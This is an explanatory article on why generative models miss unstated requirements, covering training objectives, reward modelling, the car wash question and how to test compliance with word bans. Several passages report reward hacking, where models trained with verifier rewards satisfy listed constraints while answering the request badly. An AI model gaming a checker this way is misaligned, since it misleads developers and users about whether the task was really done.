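# Unstated constraints in generative models: the gap between instructions and training objectives

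## How training decides whether an instruction binds

A generative model produces text or images in response to a written prompt. Developers train it with a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise a measured quantity, called the training objective. This quantity might be the probability of text that people wrote or a score for the model's own answers. Users ask for things like a text without a certain word or a picture without a certain object, and they expect much more that they don't write down. Whether they get what they want depends partly on the prompt and partly on what the objective measured, which may not match what they asked for.

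Suppose a landlady types: "Explain to the new tenants how to use the wood stove. Don't use the word 'cosy'." Her second sentence is a word ban, an instruction not to use a given word, phrase or punctuation mark. She also expects the guide to tell the tenants to open the flue before they light anything, though her prompt doesn't mention it. A guide could avoid "cosy" but leave out the flue, and tenants who followed it could fill the flat with smoke.

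Some evidence suggests that obeying the stated part of a request can make a model worse at meeting the unstated part. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compares answers with and without a constraint on wording, using 40 prompts and eight constraints on each of three open-weight models. Under the constraints, the answers lost between 14% (Mistral) and 40% (Qwen) of their comprehensiveness, which users expected but had not asked for. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the unconstrained answer in 77–98% of pairs. Because the judge was itself a language model, the exact sizes deserve some caution, but the direction was the same for every model. In a further test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion one.

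### Stated and unstated constraints

A constraint is a requirement that the output must meet besides doing the task. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) defines a "condition" as a testable statement about the input and a "constraint" as a testable statement about the output. For example, it is a condition that the landlady writes in English and a constraint that the guide lacks the word "cosy". The paper also distinguishes lexical constraints, which concern words, from format constraints, which concern things like length, and from constraints on topic, syntax, or qualities such as readability and factual accuracy. These distinctions matter for training because a short program can check a word or a length, while judging readability requires a reader of some sort.

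A stated constraint is written in the prompt. An unstated constraint is missing from a place where it is needed, either the prompt or the training objective. The user may expect the constraint without writing it, or may write it in the prompt even though the model was never scored on following it during training.

| | Rewarded in training | Not rewarded in training |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the prompt | "Keep it under 150 words": a program counted words during training | "Don't use the word 'cosy'": the training score favoured a lively style, whatever the prompt banned |
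| Not written in the prompt | No invented facts: the people who compared answers for the training score marked these down | The warning about the flue: the training score came from a program that checked only for banned words |

Training, rather than the constraint itself, determines which column a constraint belongs in. If people who know stoves had compared the answers during training, the flue warning would have been in the left column, and the landlady would not have needed to mention it. The right-hand column also occurs in practice. *LIFT* (2026) describes training with a checker that gives full marks to an answer that meets every listed constraint, without testing whether it answers the question.

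### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each position in a huge collection. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the collection, where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. This raises the likelihood of the text as people wrote it. The sum does not measure whether the text follows instructions. If a web page contains a request for a text without "cosy" and a reply that uses the word anyway, training raises the probability of that reply as it would for any other text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions. This mismatch was their starting point for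 InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. They wanted a model to respect both explicit intentions, such as instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful.

Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and use the same calculation as before to raise the likelihood of those answers. For InstructGPT, 40 contractors supplied the labels, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas placing examples in a prompt does not.

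When a model is trained on example answers, a word ban can affect the objective only through those examples. If they pair bans with answers that obey them, the model becomes more likely to obey a ban. The signal is rather faint, because nothing in an answer marks where the banned word might have gone. An answer about stoves written under a ban on "cosy", for example, contains hundreds of tokens about stoves. Training on it makes "cosy" less likely at each position, but it does the same to every other word the writer didn't use there.

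Reinforcement learning turns the procedure round: the model writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward. In the InstructGPT version, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. An algorithm called PPO, which limits how far each update can go, then adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The usual reward model rests on a simple assumption about choices, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂,

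P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))],

so only the difference between the two rewards counts. This can teach constraints. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors found InstructGPT more reliable than its predecessor GPT-3 at following explicit constraints in the instruction.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Whether the model learns a ban this way depends on the pairs. If both answers in a pair avoid "cosy", or both use it, the comparison carries little information about a ban on that word.

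The reward can come from sources other than people. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists fixed rules, knowledge bases, tools such as compilers, and language models acting as judges. A verifier, a program that checks whether an output meets a stated constraint, belongs with the fixed rules. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) likewise describes training with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic checker. The order of the training stages has become fairly settled, at least in open recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

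In the last stage of training, many current runs use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), which trains Olmo 3 models this way, uses groups of eight. Suppose a prompt bans the word "cosy", all eight answers contain it, and the reward only tests for the ban. All eight answers get the same score, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A ban that the model never follows by chance is therefore hard to teach by reward alone, even when the reward measures compliance correctly.

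In 2022 Gârbacea and Mei thought that training could not take conditions on the output into account at all, because such conditions are hard to express in the objective and usually not differentiable (the result of a yes-or-no test does not change smoothly with small changes in the weights). Reinforcement learning with verifier rewards can now do this even when the test is not differentiable, because it needs only a score for the finished answer. Gârbacea and Mei also warned that optimising crude automatic scores often makes text worse while the scores rise. In line with that warning, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) finds that models trained with verifier rewards tend to satisfy constraints well but answer the request badly.

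Most image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise with the picture's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. The prompt reaches the network only through a text encoder, which turns the words into numbers that steer each step. A setting called guidance can strengthen their effect. The basic training objective is to reduce the error in the noise estimate, so "a kitchen with no lamp" affects the result only to the extent that similar captions accompanied lampless pictures in training, and captions mostly name what a picture shows. If the encoder also produces nearly the same numbers for "no lamp" as for "lamp", the image network has little information to distinguish them. Some developers also use reward training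 for image generators. Wu's survey describes ImageReward, a reward model built from experts' preferences between images, which its makers then used to tune a diffusion model.

### What the reward does to an instruction

Reward on its own is a dangerous thing to maximise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under a bare reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few tied ones. This would happen even with a perfect reward. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

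average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers that π produces. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

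π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The left side is the probability that the ideally trained model π* gives to answer y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side must be divided by its sum over all possible answers to make the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, a multiplier λ enforces that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) times exp(r(y)/β) times a constant that is the same for all answers.

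*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result's exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read this form as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their reading, the natural target for an absolute ban on cursing is the distribution obtained by multiplying the reference probability by 0 for any text that contains a curse and by 1 for any other, then rescaling. (Their paper prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, but the intention is clear.) A finite reward can only approach that target.

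To see where an instruction enters, split the prompt x into the request q and the ban c, and compare an answer y₁ that uses "cosy" with an answer y₂ that does not:

π*(y₁|q,c) / π*(y₂|q,c) = [π_ref(y₁|q,c) / π_ref(y₂|q,c)] · exp([r(q,c,y₁) − r(q,c,y₂)]/β).

The ban c appears in two places on the right, and it can act only through these. The reference model may already have learned from its examples to avoid words that a prompt bans, or the ban may change the difference between the two reward scores. Raising the reward by the same amount for every answer to a prompt with a ban has no effect, because the increase cancels in the subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged.

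An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the reference model uses "cosy" in half of its stove guides, and in a tenth of them when the prompt bans the word. Suppose also that reinforcement learning gives a bonus of 1 to guides in a lively style, that these are exactly the guides that use "cosy", and that β is 0.5. The bonus multiplies the odds of the word by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4. Finally, suppose the developers add a penalty of 2 for using the word when the prompt bans it, so guides that break the ban get a net reward of −1.

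| Invented example | Odds of "cosy" | Probability of "cosy" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no ban | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reference model, ban | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| After the style bonus, no ban | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| After the style bonus, ban | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| After the style bonus and the penalty, ban | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The bonus raises the word's probability under the ban to about 0.45, nearly what it was without the ban before reinforcement learning. The ban still divides the odds by nine, as it did before reinforcement learning, so a comparison of outputs with and without the ban would show a large effect. Yet the landlady would find "cosy" in almost half the guides. The penalty fixes this only because it outweighs the bonus. A penalty of 1 would cancel the bonus exactly and return the probability to 0.10.

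In practice, rewards may depend on the prompt less than they should. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, observe that a reward model can fit its training comparisons without using the prompt, because almost every pair of answers is different and the model only has to score the better answer higher. They replaced the prompts in one published reward model's training data with other prompts, and the model's score gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed centred near their original values. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a well-written answer may deserve some of its lead over a sloppy one whatever the prompt.

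In their second experiment, Mao and colleagues copied half of a preference dataset, added to each copied prompt an instruction to answer at the greatest or the smallest possible length, and reversed the preference to fit that instruction. The right choice now depended on the added instruction. A reward model with ordinary training came to favour the originally rejected answers, and its average score on a standard test of reward models fell to 46.4, against 52.0 for one trained on the original data alone. When they gave priority to comparisons that the answers alone did not already settle, the score recovered to 51.6. The model was small (one billion parameters) and the dataset was artificial, but the constraint was stated plainly. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a related weakness, that removing the question from the input generally changed reward models'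 scores less than other cuts did.

Mao and colleagues use the term "prompt-free reward" for the part of the score that depends only on the answer. In the formula, a prompt-free reward multiplies the odds of "cosy" by the same factor whether or not the landlady banned the word (fourth row of the table above).

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the same style bonus would push the probability of "cosy" above 0.999 despite the ban. Published settings can be far lower. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for instruction following, uses a coefficient of 0.0001 on the penalty, although such figures mean little without the scale of the reward and the details of the code. With a coefficient that small, the reference model would hardly affect the end point, but real runs stop long before they get there.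 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which a reward pushes than to the final probability.

It also treats every prompt separately, while a real network uses one set of weights for all of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for playful style that applied only under one personality's prompt. The creature metaphors it favoured rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. A style bonus can therefore weaken the landlady's ban even if no one applied it to a prompt like hers.

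## Finding the requirements a request leaves out

The landlady can tell the model to mention the flue only if she thinks of it, and she has opened it every winter evening for years without giving it a thought. Software engineers call the constraints on a product its requirements, and they treat finding them as a separate job. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies some of the engineers' methods to prompts.

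Some requirements came from already published prompts for the same task. Others came from asking a language model, GPT-4o, to imagine how an answer might fail. The rest came from real errors, which GPT-4o found by looking for omissions in the outputs of three smaller models given the prompts.

The landlady can do all of this in an afternoon. If she reads another landlord's stove guide, she may find a warning against tipping hot ash into a plastic bin. Picturing the tenants' first cold evening might remind her to mention the flue, or the risk of a child touching the glass. If she generates a dozen guides and reads them as someone who has never lit a fire would, she will probably find a few more gaps.

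Most people look for missing requirements by reading outputs, and often do nothing else. Yang and colleagues point out that this misses requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as a travel adviser's need to mention visas for trips abroad but not for domestic ones. It also misses requirements that fail rarely but badly, and some that are hard to check by eye, such as whether the sights in an itinerary are near one another.

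The next step is to find out which requirements the model meets without being prompted. Each requirement needs a check, which can be a short program or, if code can't test it, a language model acting as judge. The landlady leaves the requirement out of the prompt, generates a batch of guides and counts how many meet it anyway. She then adds only the requirements the model doesn't reliably meet and runs all the checks again, because a new line in the prompt can make the model fail a requirement it met before.

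Showing that a model reliably meets an unstated requirement takes many runs. If a fraction f of outputs fail, the chance that n independent outputs all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 14% of guides fail to mention the flue, a batch of twenty will still all mention it about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 outputs with no failures. For a warning about smoke, it makes more sense to include the requirement in the request than to test whether the model meets it unprompted.

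### What models supply unasked

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They used 20 requirements for each task, keeping only those that at least one of three human annotators had picked as important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they varied which ten so that every requirement appeared equally often.

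Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and only 22.9% for conditional ones, like the visa reminder. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers have already trained common format preferences into their models, whereas corner cases are hard to predict. If so, training rewarded these format preferences, and a prompt doesn't need to mention them.

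Developers don't seem to be good at telling which requirements they need to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts even when the test prompt left them out, so those developers had stated many they didn't need to.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. The judges agreed with people in 95.6% of sampled cases, which makes a 98% cut-off hard to apply precisely. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, even though it drew up the candidate requirements. All three models were old by late 2026. Since o3-mini met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama did, newer models quite possibly meet more. It is less clear whether they have caught up on conditional requirements, and the 2026 tests developed from the car wash question suggest that they haven't entirely.

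Unstated requirements were also less stable, with rates that varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as those for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share among stated ones. Outputs became 48% less likely to be skimmable between the May and August versions of GPT-4o. A developer who had found a few outputs easy to skim in May would have had no reason to write that requirement down and no check to catch the change.

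Stating every requirement in a prompt can make a model less likely to follow each one. When a requirement was the only one in the prompt, models followed it 98.7% of the time on average, though bans on particular words can be harder to follow. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a line asking for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

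So choosing what to state becomes a search problem, and Yang and colleagues built two programs to do the searching. One decides which requirements go into the prompt. Write rᵢ = 1 if the prompt states requirement i, and rᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for

r* = argmax f(r), with r = (r₁, …, rₙ),

where f(r) is the average rate at which outputs meet all the requirements, stated or not. Twenty requirements allow more than a million combinations. The program had a budget of nine, and it used a standard statistical method to propose combinations resembling those that had scored well so far. The other program, COPRO-R, searches over wording. It builds on an existing tool in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, but it scores each rewrite with the separate checks for each requirement instead of a general mark out of ten.

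Starting from prompts that gave Llama 19 requirements, the two programs raised average accuracy by 4.8 points (3.8 for selection and 5.8 for rewriting). The selection program also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Two ordinary optimisers without the separate checks gave no consistent gain, and the one from OpenAI more than doubled the prompts' length. The two programs' results were rather uneven, and on travel advice both scored within a point of the original prompt. Someone who already has a check for each requirement loses little by trying these programs, but building trustworthy checks is most of the work.

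### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the question doesn't mention this and hardly anyone would think to. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of 53 models in which only five gave the right answer across repeated trials.

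John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969. In what became known as the frame problem, a program that reasons about an action has to work out which facts the action leaves unchanged. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, adds that such a program has no principled way of determining which unstated facts are relevant. In the car wash question, the relevant fact is that the car stays in the driveway if its owner walks. Similarly, the flue stays shut until somebody opens it.

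However, a model might answer "drive" because it favours driving on any errand, not because it has taken the car into account. To test this, Li and colleagues suggest asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. If the model still answers "drive", its first answer was correct, but not because it took the car into account.

Their most precise experiment used seven open-weight models, whose word probabilities a researcher can compute exactly. For each prompt they calculated

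s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the curve of s for the car wash would be a flat line below zero, whatever the distance. None of the seven models produced a flat line. The car wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) and lay below it by a roughly constant amount δ:

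s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

The average shift δ in the log-odds of walking ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. A shift of δ multiplies the odds by exp(δ), so the errand divided the odds of walking by about seven in one model and by more than 20,000 in another. The errand lowered these odds without outweighing the short distance, just as the invented ban on "cosy" lowered the odds of that word without outweighing the style bonus.

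Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six phrasings of the question at 100 metres, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on all six phrasings, but its preference also varied with distance. It barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a shift of −2.5 was enough to keep its score below zero, in favour of driving. Replacing the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop produced the same pattern.

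This experiment forced the choice immediately after the question, so it measures only which way a model leans before it has written any reasoning. A model that reasons at length might choose differently.

Li and colleagues built CORE-100 for models that output only text. It has 100 everyday questions, each in two versions that differ by about a word. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, and the sensible choice changes. Human raters had to agree on the better choice in both versions before a pair was included. Ten models then answered each version seven times with their default reasoning settings.

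| | Constraint applies: picks the option it calls for | Constraint removed: picks that option anyway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The scores in the human row are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. All ten models, including the six not shown in the table, were more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost no real constraints, but in 18% of its answers to the altered questions, it chose as if the constraint still applied.

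The models still did worst on questions like the car wash one, where an object had to be present at the destination. They picked the right option 73% of the time on these, against at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The results are from July 2026, so they don't cover models released that autumn. The original question was also famous by then, and some models may have been trained on it, which would inflate their scores.

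Paired requests like these are useful for testing a conditional requirement. The landlady who wants to know whether the model mentions the flue because of the stove can also request a guide to the electric heater. If that guide mentions the flue too, the model is adding the warning regardless of the appliance.

### Prompts that bring the missing fact out

Jo looked for a prompt that would get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer "drive" without telling it that the car must be there, and ran each version 20 times. The model never answered correctly when given the bare question or when cast as an expert adviser. Adding facts about the user, including that her Honda was parked in the driveway, produced six right answers. Instructing the model to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, a scheme borrowed from job interview training, produced 17.

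Jo attributes the difference to the task line, which was about the car in all 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", driving is the natural answer. When the prompt only supplied the facts, nothing made the model use them before answering.

This small study tested one question, and only in the version where driving is right. A prompt that pushed the model towards driving on every errand would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tested for this by trying three prompts on four models and scoring both versions of each CORE-100 question. One prompt had the model break the goal down into steps and resources. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, one gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small (0.04 on the difference in the table's last column). Another prompt had the model list the conditions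 necessary for reaching the goal. On a looser set of 500 prompts, it had raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the CORE-100 pairs, it mainly made GPT-5.4 apply constraints that weren't there more often.

Adding the missing fact to the question helped, mainly for the models that had been overlooking it. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 points on the questions where the constraint applied, while seven of the ten models gained 7 points or fewer. This fits the advice to state only what the model doesn't already supply.

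A bug in an interview coaching product led to a second paper less than two weeks after the first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same four-step instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, both in the original ten-line prompt and in the product's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With the short prompt, the instruction now gave the right answer in all 100 runs. With the long prompt, it gave the right answer in none of 20 runs for one user profile and six of 20 for another.

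Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first. In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Walk", went through the four steps, concluded that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Reasoning written after the answer can't change the opening line, which may be all that someone in a live interview has time to read.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the long prompt also gave the model a persona and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. If the reasoning had only come too late, the outputs should still have mentioned that the car must be there, but none of the 20 from the profile that scored zero did. Perhaps the word limit left no room for the four steps. Deleting the suspect line and running the question again would help show whether that line was the cause. Jo retracted the first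 paper's suggestion that its results supported the product's design. The practical lesson is to test a fix inside the prompt where it will be used.

### Stating, guessing and asking

Even after a careful search, some requirements will remain unstated, and the model then has to guess or ask. OpenAI addresses such cases in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In the announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

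The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new text, in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that "follows instructions only literally" fails in cases its users didn't foresee, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions and consider other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can. It should check with people when they might not stand by the request on reflection.

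The phrase predates the revision. OpenAI's earlier explainer, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says models should prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. It also says models acting on a user's behalf should fill in missing details while controlling side effects.

Two examples from the revised Spec show when OpenAI lets a model assume an unstated requirement and when the model should ask. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the first, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may assume that predictable hours still matter to her, because she has mentioned them before, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. In the second, a user tells the model to order chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in the available context mentions a severe peanut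 allergy. The model should ask before ordering. The Spec counts it as a mistake to order without mentioning the allergy or to add a note about it without telling the user.

Mowshowitz agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts. More broadly, he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train them on it.

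Whether to guess or ask depends on a rough comparison. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong, L the harm a wrong guess would do, and c the inconvenience of a question to the person. Asking is worthwhile when p · L > c. With the allergy, p may be small, but a wrong guess could kill someone. With the tone of a stove guide, the person can request another version in half a minute, so the model may as well guess. Asking whether the car needs to be at the car wash would only annoy people, because p is practically zero. Stating the assumption, as in the job example, lowers L with almost no effort, provided that the person reads the answer before anyone acts on it. This helps less when the model places the order itself.

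A model must detect that something is missing before it can ask about it, a weakness of asking that this comparison does not show. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to detect ambiguity in users' requests. A model that immediately answers "walk" will not ask where the car is. Questions therefore work best for preferences that only the user knows, like the predictable hours, and do little for facts that both the user and the model have overlooked, which could easily include the flue.

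How often the prompt will run also matters. The landlady needs one guide and can try again if the first is poor. A developer whose product writes stove guides for thousands of landlords can't read them all, and the tenants can't tell what is missing. It is safer for the developer to state any requirement whose omission could hurt someone, even if the model nearly always supplies it, then let the model guess the rest and check each guess after every update.

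## Measuring whether a model obeys a word ban

One of those checks might look for a banned word. A batch of guides without the word doesn't prove that the model obeys the ban. The model might rarely use the word even without the ban, or the batch might be too small to catch a lapse.

### Building the test

The tester runs the same prompts with and without the ban, changing nothing else, and generates many outputs for each. The runs without the ban show how often the word appears by default. Suppose 3% of stove guides contain "cosy" by default. Then 60 guides written under a ban would all lack the word about one time in six, even if the ban had no effect (0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16). If half of the guides contain it by default, 60 guides without the word would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

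Chat products usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a guide that contains the banned word "cosy" on some runs and not on others. A test that checks only the model's most likely answer would miss this, so the test should use the same settings as the product.

The program should ignore capitals and match whole words, because otherwise a ban on "ash" would catch "washing" and "splash". Before looking at any outputs, the tester should also decide which variants count, such as whether "cosiness" or the American "cozy" breaks a ban on "cosy". *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) describes a benchmark that bans only the exact word. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) follows the party game Taboo and counts any word with the same stem or dictionary form. Someone who bans "cosy" would probably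 object to "cosiness" too, but a stem rule can also catch unrelated words, so it's safer to count exact matches and variants separately. Punctuation marks such as em dashes need a separate search.

The program will flag some uses of a banned word that a user wouldn't care about. A model may open with "Here is a guide that avoids the word 'cosy'" and then never use the word in the guide itself. Vasileva found a similar problem with bans on a single letter. Of 5,267 failures across 15 models, 989 were refusals that used the letter while explaining why the task wasn't feasible, and another 210 came from restating the rule. For GPT-5.2, refusals made up 443 of 493 failures. A refusal may be just as useless to the user, but it needs a different remedy, so someone should read a sample of the flagged outputs.

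An empty page would pass every check so far, so the test also needs a separate score for whether the output answers the request. *One Token Away from Collapse* found that constraints on wording can remove much of an answer's content. A person or a judge model can compare outputs from the two sets of runs, ideally without knowing which had the ban. For the stove guide, they might check whether it explains the flue and what to do with the ash. Averaging this score with the compliance rate would hide a model that avoids "cosy" by leaving out half the instructions.

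In a long conversation, the model may also have failed to retain the ban. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) checks for this by asking the model to restate its constraints at the end. The benchmark counts a run as "knows-but-violates" if the restatement is at least 80% accurate but the work stretches or breaks a constraint. Repeating the ban more often probably wouldn't help much in such a case.

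### What a clean run proves

Suppose none of n independent outputs contains the word. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the exact form of the bound. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 60 clean outputs the exact bound is 4.9%, so the test rules out only violation rates above about 5%. A rate of 3% would still be quite possible, and at that rate a product that writes 10,000 guides a month would send out about 300 containing the banned word. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean outputs. A single violation among 60 outputs raises the bound to nearly 8%.

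Sixty outputs from one prompt show a good deal about that prompt but, unlike one output from each of 60 prompts, little about the rest, because some prompts make the word far more likely than others. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, also from medicine, points out that a report of zero events depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the program doesn't search for "cozy", it will report no uses of the word, however many guides contain it.

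### Semantic pressure

How often a ban fails depends partly on how likely the model was to use the word without the ban. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. Each of the 2,500 prompts had a gap with one obvious answer, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". The model had to answer in one word, and the obvious word was banned. It answered each prompt 16 times under the ban, which produced 40,000 samples.

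Rana calls the probability of the word without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀:

P₀ = Σ p(s | prompt without the ban) · p(the word ends after s).

The sum runs over the token sequences s that spell the word, with different capitalization and with or without a leading space. If s has several tokens, p(s) is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The second factor excludes longer words that begin with the banned one. P₀ is therefore the probability that the model's answer would start with the word without the ban.

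| Semantic pressure P₀ | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | 95% interval | Fitted curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4–6.6% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8–18.3% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5–26.6% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3–25.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3–46.7% | 39% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve that Rana fitted to the results:

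p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

At P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the curve gives about a 6% probability of a violation. At P₀ = 0.9, the expression is −0.47 and the probability is about 39%. As P₀ goes from 0 to 1, the odds of a violation rise about sixteenfold.

The ban reduced the use of banned words on average. Words in the top row would have appeared at least 80% of the time without the ban, and they appeared 44% of the time with it. A rate of 44% is still high for an instruction as plain as "do not use this word".

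Pressure does not reliably predict whether the ban will hold for an individual prompt. Rana sorted the 903 prompts in the top row by outcome and found that the ban failed for 438 and held for 465. A rough calculation from the averages and intervals in the table suggests that pressure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in violation rates between prompts. Rana claimed in the paper's first version that pressure explained 78%, but later found several errors in the code and reran every experiment. Rana now notes that individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

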